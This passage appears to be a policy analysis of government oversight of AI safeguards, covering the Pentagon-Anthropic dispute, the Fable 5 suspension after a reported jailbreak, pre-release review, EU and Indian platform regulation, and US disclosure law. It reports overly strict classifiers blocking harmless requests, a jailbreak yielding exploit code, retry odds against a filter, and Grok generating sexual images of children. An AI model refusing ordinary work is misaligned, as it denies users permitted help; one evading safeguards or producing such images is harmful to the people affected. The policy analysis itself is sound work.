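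Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, complained about Anthropic's secrecy, writing that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In court the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. According to Lin, the government was left with only the claim that officials couldn't trust Anthropic, which they based on its criticism of them. A company that reveals little can give officials a reason to distrust it, but it isn't clear that more disclosure would have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon could already test the model.

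The case is now in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) notes that Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk. At the May hearing, two of the judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical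 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but Lin has ruled against the much wider ban.

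### Fable 5 from launch to return

The government's next clash with Anthropic did involve classifiers. On 9 June, the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers were easy to trigger. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* reports that journalists found even "what are mitochondria" could trigger them.

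On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had seen the Amazon researchers' report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. An export control is an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same method, but it let the government act within days and without a new law.

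Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic and the government negotiated privately. They reviewed the evidence with Amazon, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. SpeechMap reports that more than a hundred security executives, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a public letter saying the model had only done routine defensive work. On 16 June the Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and suggested that it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

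On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because officials could approve who used it. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public got it back on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

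### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor because eight other models could write the same exploit code that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers, and because the technique unlocked only routine defensive work. The company first called the suspension a misunderstanding, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

The administration's public explanation was much less detailed. According to FedScoop, officials claimed that the possibility of bypassing the models' restrictions was a national security concern. The concern had some basis. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than "all but the most skilled human security experts", and Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. The safeguards were three days old, and a small gap in them might have been the first of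 many.

Anthropic's account of the bypass is more persuasive, because it names the models that could do the same thing. But officials may not have known this on 12 June, and there was no agreed way to judge how serious a particular jailbreak was. Anthropic accepts that governments lack a standard for when to act. The government could have asked Anthropic for a few days of testing before taking a product away from every user. The public record doesn't explain why it chose not to.

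Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in "over 99% of cases". This figure covers only that technique and doesn't mean that Fable 5 resists 99% of jailbreaks. An attacker may also be able to try many times. If each of 100 attempts independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and Anthropic might ban the account. Anthropic also says that what gets through in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

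The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how much more often, so readers can't judge whether blocking the bypass justified the extra false alarms. Even a modest increase could be too much if the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the new classifier also allowed Anthropic to put its product back on the market, which mattered far more to the company than annoying a few programmers.

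### What SpeechMap infers about the talks

An essay from SpeechMap, a project that measures what AI models refuse to help people say, argues that how Anthropic and the government settled matters more than the jailbreak. The author, who drafted it with Claude ("Fable 5, as far as I know"), calls the result the first government-negotiated speech boundary in a leading AI model. Some of the essay's claims have much better support than others.

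| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Anthropic's announcement |
| Commerce approved the model's return | The Commerce Secretary said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as SpeechMap quotes him |
| The new classifier blocks more harmless requests | Anthropic's announcement |
| Officials reviewed and negotiated particular thresholds | SpeechMap's inference |
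| Anthropic can no longer loosen its cybersecurity filters | SpeechMap's inference |
| Officials may have made demands about biology too | SpeechMap's inference, which it says nobody can confirm or rule out |

The evidence does not fully support the claim about thresholds. Officials who approved the model accepted whatever thresholds it had, but they may have tested it only by attacking it and watching what it blocked. Anthropic and the government may have discussed actual numbers, but no public document shows that they did.

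Anthropic might plausibly hesitate now to loosen its cybersecurity filters without asking the government, having just lost its newest product for nineteen days over a gap it considered trivial. But when Fable 5 returned, the company also said it would keep working to reduce wrongful blocks. In August it rewrote its biology classifier, which then blocked far fewer requests. This suggests that the company was willing to change some of the safeguards officials had tested, though it may have cleared the change with them first, and outsiders have no way to know.

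That uncertainty is SpeechMap's best point. It gives three possible histories of the biology filters: officials never mentioned them, officials would have made demands if the filters had not already met them, or officials did make demands, which the filters already met. A user would see the same refusals in all three cases. Even a request for government records might not settle the matter, because there would be no demand to find if the company had complied before anyone asked.

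SpeechMap calls this "algorithmic prior restraint". Prior restraint is the legal term for stopping speech before publication, as England once did by licensing printing presses. The law professor Jack Balkin has applied the idea to governments that pressure online platforms to block posts. SpeechMap argues that AI filters act even earlier, because they can keep a person from getting help to write the post. The person can still write it alone, but SpeechMap compares the extra effort to a tax, which will matter more as people write more with AI.

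The comparison is useful but somewhat overstated. A user whose request was flagged usually still got an answer from a weaker but capable model. SpeechMap's own early tests found changes in only a small fraction of prompts after Fable 5 returned. SpeechMap also accepts that "speech was nobody's target". It is concerned that a later government could use the same process to target speech, and the small measured change is no evidence against that.

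SpeechMap wants companies and governments to publish what officials asked for, who asked, under what authority, and what standard they applied. It says there is "no legitimate secrecy interest" in refusal criteria. That claim is too strong for a weakness that a company hasn't fixed yet, but it is much more convincing for officials' demands, because knowing that an official asked for broader filters on debugging would hardly help anyone break into a computer.

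### The order and the GPT-5.6 preview

The administration had announced a gentler approach ten days before it suspended Fable 5. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required a group led by the NSA to design a framework for reviewing powerful models. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws.

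Just Security points out that the order describes both arrangements as voluntary and says it creates no mandatory licence. It argues that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create one lawfully. SpeechMap criticises officials for ignoring the new review process when they acted against Fable 5. This criticism is a little unfair, because on 12 June there was only an instruction to design the process.

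The government influenced another release the same month. On 26 June OpenAI began previewing its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. SpeechMap reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the preview, and that the government knew who the participants were and approved them. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it didn't think this arrangement should become the long-term default.

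This request limited who could use the model, and no public account suggests that it changed what the model would refuse. It also didn't need a legal order, because OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its newest models overnight and had good reason to think that turning down the request would have serious consequences. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued the same day that the order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Two cases in one month are reasonable evidence for this, although neither case used the framework that the order had called for.

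### A framework the public can't read

The administration finished the framework around 1 August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the public still didn't know in October which models it covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would affect safety as well as secrecy, because Britain's AI Security Institute, which has found serious flaws in American companies' safeguards, couldn't look for flaws in new models that the companies weren't allowed to show it.

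Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, asked for the records on 7 August and sued four parts of the government on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that advanced models should face rigorous safety tests, but that officials are choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which products companies can release. Protect Democracy also points to the administration's retaliation against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

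The government answered on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page.

| Record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cites as its record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 |
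| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

The government says disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relies on exemptions for information protected by a cybersecurity law and for internal deliberations. For the messages, it says the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which companies join the clearinghouse, but the government listed no such record. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep the documents secret.

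In the list of withheld records, the first message to an AI company is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI began its preview and the government approved the partial return of Mythos 5. The list includes no model names, so the timing could be a coincidence. But the list shows that officials were sending companies the names of approved users more than a month before they finished the framework for doing so.

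Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A company may not want rivals to know who its customers are, and the framework might reveal which cyber capabilities worry the government most. But these reasons seem unlikely to justify withholding every line of a seven-page document about what private companies may volunteer to do. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the review covers only dangerous capabilities or also what a model says about politics.

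### What disclosure added

The government's leverage in these cases seems to have come mostly from its other powers.

| Case | What officials already had | Source of leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | The contract terms, the model and their own tests | Contracts, blacklisting and the threat of compulsion | Anthropic kept both restrictions and lost the Pentagon's business |
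| Fable 5 | Amazon's report of a bypass | Export controls | Anthropic trained a stricter classifier |
| GPT-5.6 | Not public | A request soon after the Fable 5 suspension | OpenAI limited access to approved partners |

CAISI had tested some of Anthropic's earlier classifiers in 2025, so at least part of the government knew something about how the company's safeguards worked. But Anthropic traces the June order to the Amazon report. Amazon's researchers found the gap by prompting the model, and officials could have acted on their report even if Anthropic had never shown anyone a classifier.

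In June, more disclosure followed government pressure. Anthropic let CAISI test its old and new safeguards while an order kept its product off the market. It then promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Anthropic presents this as an extension of nearly two years of voluntary work, and it may well have agreed to some of it anyway. But a company that opens its safeguards to officials while an order keeps its product offline is disclosing under compulsion.

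Disclosure also gave Anthropic a way to end the ban. If CAISI hadn't been able to test the new classifier, the government would have had to take the company's word that it worked or keep the ban in place. Private disclosure can benefit a firm with good safeguards by letting a competent official confirm that they work, but only if the officials who test the safeguards can persuade those who issue the orders. CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic evidently hadn't prevented the suspension.

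The civil-liberties objection is stronger when applied to what officials can do after disclosure. Officials who see a model and its safeguards before release can ask for changes while the company is waiting to launch, when delay is most expensive. China's register similarly began as a way to inform regulators and became a way to hold back products. The American process so far seems to concern security, and companies can challenge the government in independent courts, as Anthropic has done with some success. But the purchasing memo already allows other officials to ask about political bias, and a future administration could try to combine those questions with the pre-release review.

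Courts can help more when the pressure is public. Trump and Hegseth announced their punishment of Anthropic online and gave their reasons, and Lin used those statements as evidence of retaliation. No similar record exists for the Fable 5 talks. If an official had asked Anthropic to make an unrelated rule stricter, the company would have had a strong reason to agree quietly, and users would have had no evidence to bring to court.

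The clearest sign that disclosure added to the government's power would be a demand that officials could have made only after reading a company's disclosures, such as a demand to remove a particular line from an unpublished system prompt. The public record of these cases contains no such demand, but that is only weak evidence that none was made, because the relevant talks were private and the government is withholding its records. Agencies' purchases under M-26-04 may eventually provide better evidence, since an agency that wants a supplier to correct a model's bias will usually have to complain in writing before it can end the contract.

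## Platform moderation rules, regulators and the courts

Governments have pressed AI companies about their safeguards for only a few years, and much of the record is still secret. They have argued with social media companies about moderation for more than a decade, and subpoenas, lawsuits and a former executive's testimony have made much of that dispute public. Moderation rules set out which user posts a platform removes or demotes. The big platforms publish their main rules but keep more detailed staff instructions private. Officials could read the main rules long before any law made companies explain them, which makes it easier to see what the extra disclosure added.

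### What the EU can ask a platform

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, which include illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children, and explain how they will reduce those risks. Their other duties include paying for independent audits and giving researchers access to data (Peers, 2026).

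The European Commission supervises these companies and can examine more than their published rules. Article 40, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, lets it make a platform explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms. Article 69 lets officials question key staff about algorithms and data handling during inspections, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to the algorithms and databases themselves, according to the law firm Freshfields.

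Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act lists changing a platform's terms as one way to reduce a risk. The European Commission officials who examine a platform's rules can therefore also tell the company that the rules are inadequate, and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, although the Act doesn't let them order it to delete a lawful post. The Commission has similar powers over AI companies under the AI Act.

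### What enforcement has produced

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, fining X €120 million for misleading design, poor transparency about advertising and restricting researchers' access to data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026. The second, larger fine went to Temu, a Chinese shopping site. Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* explains that Temu had failed to assess its risks properly, relying on general information about online shopping without checking whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products.

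Most of the other recent cases concern children or the design of the service. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, lists preliminary findings against Meta over children under 13, against four pornography sites that checked visitors' ages only by asking them, and against TikTok over features such as infinite scroll. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports a further step against TikTok in November. On 3 December the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of these advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of views, and suggests remedies such as verifying advertisers' identities. Meta can now read the Commission's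 file and reply before any final decision.

None of these actions punished a company for allowing a political opinion. That is decent evidence of how the Commission uses its formal powers, but not much evidence of what officials ask for in meetings.

Under the DSA, a company can also easily leave the most important risk out of its disclosures. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. X had by then filed three annual risk reports with the Commission. None of them mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

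Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it, and wants the Commission to say so. An AI regulator would face the same problem if a company's safety report left out a model used internally, because the regulator would need to know which systems exist before it could ask good questions about them.

### The charge that Europe exports censorship

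The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee thinks the DSA is a censorship law. It subpoenaed technology companies for their communications with European officials and published its findings in *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). Its main charge is that the Commission got platforms to change their worldwide rules, and so limited what Americans can say in the United States.

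The best evidence for this comes from TikTok. In 2023 the company began revising its global guidelines to comply with the DSA, and an internal document from March 2024 said the changes were "mainly related" to that law. The new rules covered "misinformation that undermines public trust" and "media presented out of context", which are vague enough to cover many true statements. The committee also found emails in which Google staff said they didn't "really have a choice" about joining the Commission's supposedly voluntary groups on disinformation. In more than a dozen meetings of one such group, officials asked platforms about their recent "policy changes". A company that is asked this repeatedly will probably want to have a change to report. Goldman made a similar argument about mandatory transparency.

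In one case, an official request seems to have led directly to a removal. In December 2022 Commission staff asked YouTube, Twitter and TikTok to check an American documentary about vaccines and explain in writing why it was still up. YouTube answered that it had removed the film.

Other examples are weaker. The 2025 report said that a Commission workshop exercise had labelled the phrase "we need to take back our country" illegal hate speech. House Judiciary Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes the rest of the exercise, in which an imaginary user posted a picture of a woman in a hijab with the caption "Terrorist in disguise" and then repeatedly sent abusive messages to a 16-year-old girl. The 2025 report also criticised a Polish agency for flagging a TikTok post that criticised electric cars, but TikTok found no violation and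 left the post up.

The Commission called the second report "pure nonsense". *Is the EU really censoring Americans* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman said Meta had made 24.5 million moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025, and credited the DSA with Meta's reversal of almost 30% of them. He also said the Commission had opened an investigation into whether Meta was hiding political content. Committee Democrats cite Commission figures showing that platforms make over 99% of moderation decisions on their own initiative, under their own terms, and that removals ordered by authorities account for less than 0.001%.

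These figures show that officials rarely order a platform to remove a particular post, and that users can often get a removed post restored. But they don't show whether the charge that the Commission influenced platforms' rules is true. If the Commission persuaded TikTok to ban misleading context, every later removal under that rule would count as TikTok's own decision.

Claes de Vreese, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, told Thomas that platforms choose to apply European standards elsewhere and could offer different services in different places. The committee had already argued that separate national rules are expensive, intrusive and easy to evade with software that disguises a user's location. Both arguments have merit, though platforms already hide some posts in one country and leave them up in others. The Commission told platforms in May 2025 that continuous review of their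 guidelines was good practice, so it should have expected some of them to change the single set of guidelines they use worldwide.

The events in the committee's account are better explained by official pressure than by disclosure requirements. Much of the pressure came before the DSA took effect, and officials applied it using publicly available rules. None of the main examples depended on the Commission's power to inspect algorithms. The DSA added the threat of a large fine, which gave companies more reason to listen to officials.

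### Facebook's plans for China

China has blocked Facebook since 2009, and for several years the company tried to return. Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on its public policy from 2011 to 2017, told a US Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025 that, as part of this effort, Facebook had worked "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party to build and test censorship tools.

One tool was a counter that automatically sent any post with more than 10,000 views to a "chief editor" for review. Wynn-Williams testified that Facebook had switched the counters on in Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to her earlier complaint to the US financial regulator, reported by *The Washington Post*, the chief editor could also have shut down the whole service in China during social unrest. She also accused the company of briefing Chinese officials on artificial intelligence from 2015, and of removing the account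 of Guo Wengui, a US-based Chinese critic of the party, after pressure from Beijing. Facebook said at the time that Guo had published other people's personal information.

Meta, as the company is now called, said the testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said its interest in China had been public for a decade and that it doesn't operate its services there. Zuckerberg announced in 2019 that the company was no longer pursuing the plan. Meta also says it fired Wynn-Williams for poor performance, and she had a book about the company to sell.

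*The New York Times* also described the tool in her account, reporting in November 2016 that Facebook had built software to keep posts out of people's feeds in particular places and expected a Chinese partner to decide which posts to hide. The claims about Hong Kong and Taiwan are more serious but have less public evidence to support them.

On either account, Facebook was considering much more than showing officials its rules. It was designing a control panel for someone acceptable to the Chinese government to use, in return for access to a huge market. No disclosure law required this, and Facebook could stop because it had no business in China to lose. A chatbot company that already depends on Chinese users would find it much harder to stop.

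### India asks about Grok's guardrails

India's case is closer to AI because the government asked directly about a chatbot's safeguards. On 2 January 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent X a formal notice about the images Grok was making. The ministry warned of "strict legal consequences", according to the public broadcaster's report, News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026). ApniLaw's *Union Government Issues Notice to X Corp* reports that the notice demanded a technical and governance review of how Grok processes prompts, how it generates outputs and what its guardrails block. X had 72 hours to report what it had done.

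The ministry's leverage was safe harbour, the rule that a platform isn't liable for its users' posts if it meets certain conditions. Without it, a platform in India could face lawsuits and prosecutions over those posts. Sinha (2026), in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*, notes that the ministry has freely threatened platforms with the loss of this protection.

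X got two extra days and sent a long reply on 7 January. Officials complained that it described X's takedown policies but lacked details of what the company had removed and how it would prevent a repeat. X then blocked about 3,500 posts, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised stronger safeguards, according to government sources cited in Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity*. The ministry's threats led to the deletions, but no public account shows that it ever received the technical review it had asked for, and it apparently learned little about how Grok works.

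This was a reasonable use of pressure, since few people would defend the images. But the ministry also deals with political posts, and its powers grew over the year.

- From 20 February, platforms had three hours to remove unlawful content after an official or court order, instead of 36. Bordoloi (2026), in *The 3-Hour Countdown*, describes the argument over free speech that followed.
- In July the ministry summoned two senior Meta executives hours after the company had allegedly restricted an Instagram video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Hindustan Times' *Non-compliance of IT rules, generated content* (2026).
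- In August an official said the ministry might bring in a rule making its advisories and guidelines binding on platforms, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reports.

Three hours is too short for a company to get legal advice on a difficult case, so it has good reason to remove the post first and review it later. The courts have been little help to X. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected its challenge to Sahyog, a government website that officials use to send takedown notices.

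Users may soon learn more about government restrictions on posts. In August, Elon Musk said X would name the governments behind restrictions, and an Indian official replied that X must follow Indian law, according to The New Indian Express' *X will have to comply with Indian law* (2026). In December, the ministry advised platforms to show users the takedown notices that affect them. The advice doesn't cover blocking orders under Section 69A of India's IT Act, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). *The Caravan*, an Indian magazine, said officials had used that section against one of its posts, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The advice could therefore leave out some of the most important cases.

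### When American law allows forced disclosure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally stops the government from punishing people for what they say or forcing them to say things. A law that makes a company publish a report forces it to speak. Courts uphold some of these laws, depending on how good the government's reasons are, and they judge those reasons more strictly for some kinds of speech than for others. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests.

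| Test | What the government must show | A law that a court judged this way |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it; few laws pass | California's required reports on hate speech and misinformation |
| *Central Hudson* (intermediate) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | California's AB 2013, on AI training data |
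| *Zauderer* (the most lenient) | The required statement is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | A city's warning about radiation from mobile phones |

The two lower tests apply to commercial speech, such as advertising. Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most laws that required businesses to disclose facts, and most of those laws survived. In 2018, however, the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required at pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. Companies have since persuaded some courts that a scientific dispute, such as whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, also counts as a controversy.

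California's AB 587 required large platforms to report to the state's attorney general twice a year on whether their terms defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts they had acted on in each. In September 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked these requirements. The judges objected that the state was making companies give opinions on highly controversial subjects, in categories the state had chosen. They suggested that it could still require platforms to publish their terms and existing moderation policies. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed requirements.

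Courts could apply the same distinction to an AI law. A state could probably make a company publish the refusal policy it already has, but might not be able to demand a report on how its chatbot handles "misinformation". Keeping the report confidential might not make the requirement constitutional. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that online services report on how they might expose children to harmful content, although those reports went only to the state.

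### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, gave the courts an early chance to apply these tests to AI when it sued over California's AB 2013 around the time the law took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to post a general description of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued, among other things, that the state's real aim was to remove bias from training data.

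On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. He found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products, and that nothing in the law requires a company to discuss bias or change what its model says. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is stricter than *Zauderer*, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The appeal was still pending and the law was still in force when Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote in June.

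They advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie each disclosure to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the state's view of a contested issue. Parts of a safeguard file fit this advice very well. For example, the share of a fixed set of test requests that a classifier blocked is a fact about a product, and it clearly matters to customers. An explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable is a judgment, and California's SB 53 requires some such explanations. A court might compare them with the reports on risks to children that courts have already rejected. The state could answer that a classifier for nerve agents has nothing to do with which political opinions people may read. That seems the better argument, but the glyphosate cases show that judges can find scientific subjects controversial too.

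Legislators' statements could also weaken the state's defense of a transparency law. xAI cited a supporter's remark about bias, recorded in a legislative document, as evidence of a hidden purpose. Bernal gave the remark little weight, partly because no legislator had made it. A court might give more weight to a senator's statement that such a law will finally force chatbots to be fair to conservatives, or to progressives.

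### Why coercion is hard to prove

Compelled-speech rules limit what a law can make a company disclose, but they don't cover an official who reads the disclosure and then calls the company to pressure it. The Supreme Court addressed that kind of pressure in two 2024 cases.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* concerned Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, she urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with gun groups. The NRA claimed that she had also met executives at the insurer Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with such groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they can't use their power over one company to punish somebody else's views. To distinguish persuasion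 from coercion, judges consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the words mentioned consequences.

The NRA won on the legal principle but did not win damages. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the suit because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018. The department she used to run will start receiving AI companies' safety reports under the RAISE Act in January 2027, and its current officials have clearer notice than she did of what they can't do with such reports.

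In *Murthy v. Missouri*, which concerned much wider pressure, two states and five social media users said that the Biden White House and other agencies had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court decided, six to three, that they had no right to sue, so it never ruled on whether the pressure was illegal. Each had to link a particular official's request to a restriction on their own posts and show that this was likely to happen again. They couldn't, partly because the platforms had often made similar decisions before officials contacted them.

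In August 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told the House Judiciary Committee that officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta over COVID-19 posts, but that the decisions to remove them had been Meta's own. Both statements could be true, and in such cases it is hard to tell how much government pressure influenced a platform's decisions.

The NRA could identify a specific official, a meeting and an alleged offer, but a person whose request a chatbot refuses usually can't. Even if an official did ask for the rule behind the refusal, the company can say that it would have adopted the rule anyway, and that may well be true.

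### How refusals differ from removals

When a platform deletes a post, its author knows what is missing, often has a copy, and can complain. The DSA also requires the platform to give a reason and a way to appeal, and these appeals led to many of Meta's reversals. When a chatbot refuses to write something, there is no text to restore. The user can write it without help or try another model, so a refusal usually does less harm than a deletion, but it is also less likely to lead to a legal challenge.

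Chatbot refusals are easier to measure than platform removals. Outsiders can't see most of the posts that a platform has removed, but anyone can put the same request to a chatbot a hundred times, as the researchers who compared Chinese and American models did. Repeating the test a month later can show whether anything has changed. As the Oversight Board's study showed, this kind of testing doesn't reveal why a chatbot refuses. A platform may have a takedown notice for a deleted post that it could publish, while a refusal may result from a line that an engineer removed from a list of training examples two years earlier.

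American law may treat the two differently as well. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with AI systems, though it won't give the systems speech rights of their own. If they are right, ordering a chatbot to refuse to criticise a senator would restrict its users' speech, much as ordering the deletion of their posts would. Courts have not yet settled the question.

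Platforms' experience with disclosure is a poor guide to the security risk for AI companies. A spammer may gain something from a leaked moderation manual, but the big platforms publish most of their rules and still operate. Disclosing an AI company's unfixed jailbreaks would be far more dangerous, so AI companies can't necessarily disclose as much as platforms do. The comparison is closer for political control, though AI looks worse in one respect because its censorship can reach more people. Indian officials can hide one satirist's post from people in India, while a change to a model's training affects everyone who asks about the subject, perhaps in every country.

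### What kept oversight from becoming control

Access to a court helped companies mainly where the law gave judges protections to enforce. X defeated California's reporting rules because the First Amendment limits what a state can make a company say, but it lost in Karnataka, India. In China, Facebook would have had little hope of resisting a Communist Party order in court.

It also helped when officials put their demands in writing and published them. Anyone can read what the Commission wants Meta to do about scam advertisements and object if a demand seems excessive. By contrast, the Commission's May 2025 workshop was closed to the public, and the Commission told platforms not to share details. Outsiders learned what had happened there only because a congressional committee with strong views of its own issued subpoenas. Some of the committee's examples were misleading, but its opponents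 could point this out because the committee published documents.

The DSA tries to keep national supervision independent of politics. Each country's coordinator must act "with complete independence" and take no instructions from other authorities, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*. But the Commission supervises the largest platforms, and politicians run the Commission. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Musk before Musk's live interview with Donald Trump on X, warning that he would "make full use" of his powers if necessary. The Commission reportedly hadn't approved the letter, and Breton resigned the next month. India lacks even this partial separation, since the same ministry asks about guardrails, sends takedown notices and can threaten a platform's legal protection.

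The risk of censorship also depends on what officials inspect. A company can test whether its chatbot will digitally undress children in photos, which is illegal almost everywhere. But to assess harm to "civic discourse", officials have to decide which discourse is harmful. An AI inspectorate would be safer if the law gave it a short list of dangers to inspect and no power to add to it.

All these limits slow officials down. India's ministry got thousands of posts blocked in little more than a week. The Commission has to build a case, let the company respond and defend its decision in court. It was still investigating Grok in December 2026, almost a year after the images spread.

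## Giving governments limited access instead of full disclosure

A company can't take back a copy of its classifier once a government has it, but if officials test the classifier on the company's computers, the company can quickly end their access. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, based his proposal in *Structured access* (2022) on this difference.

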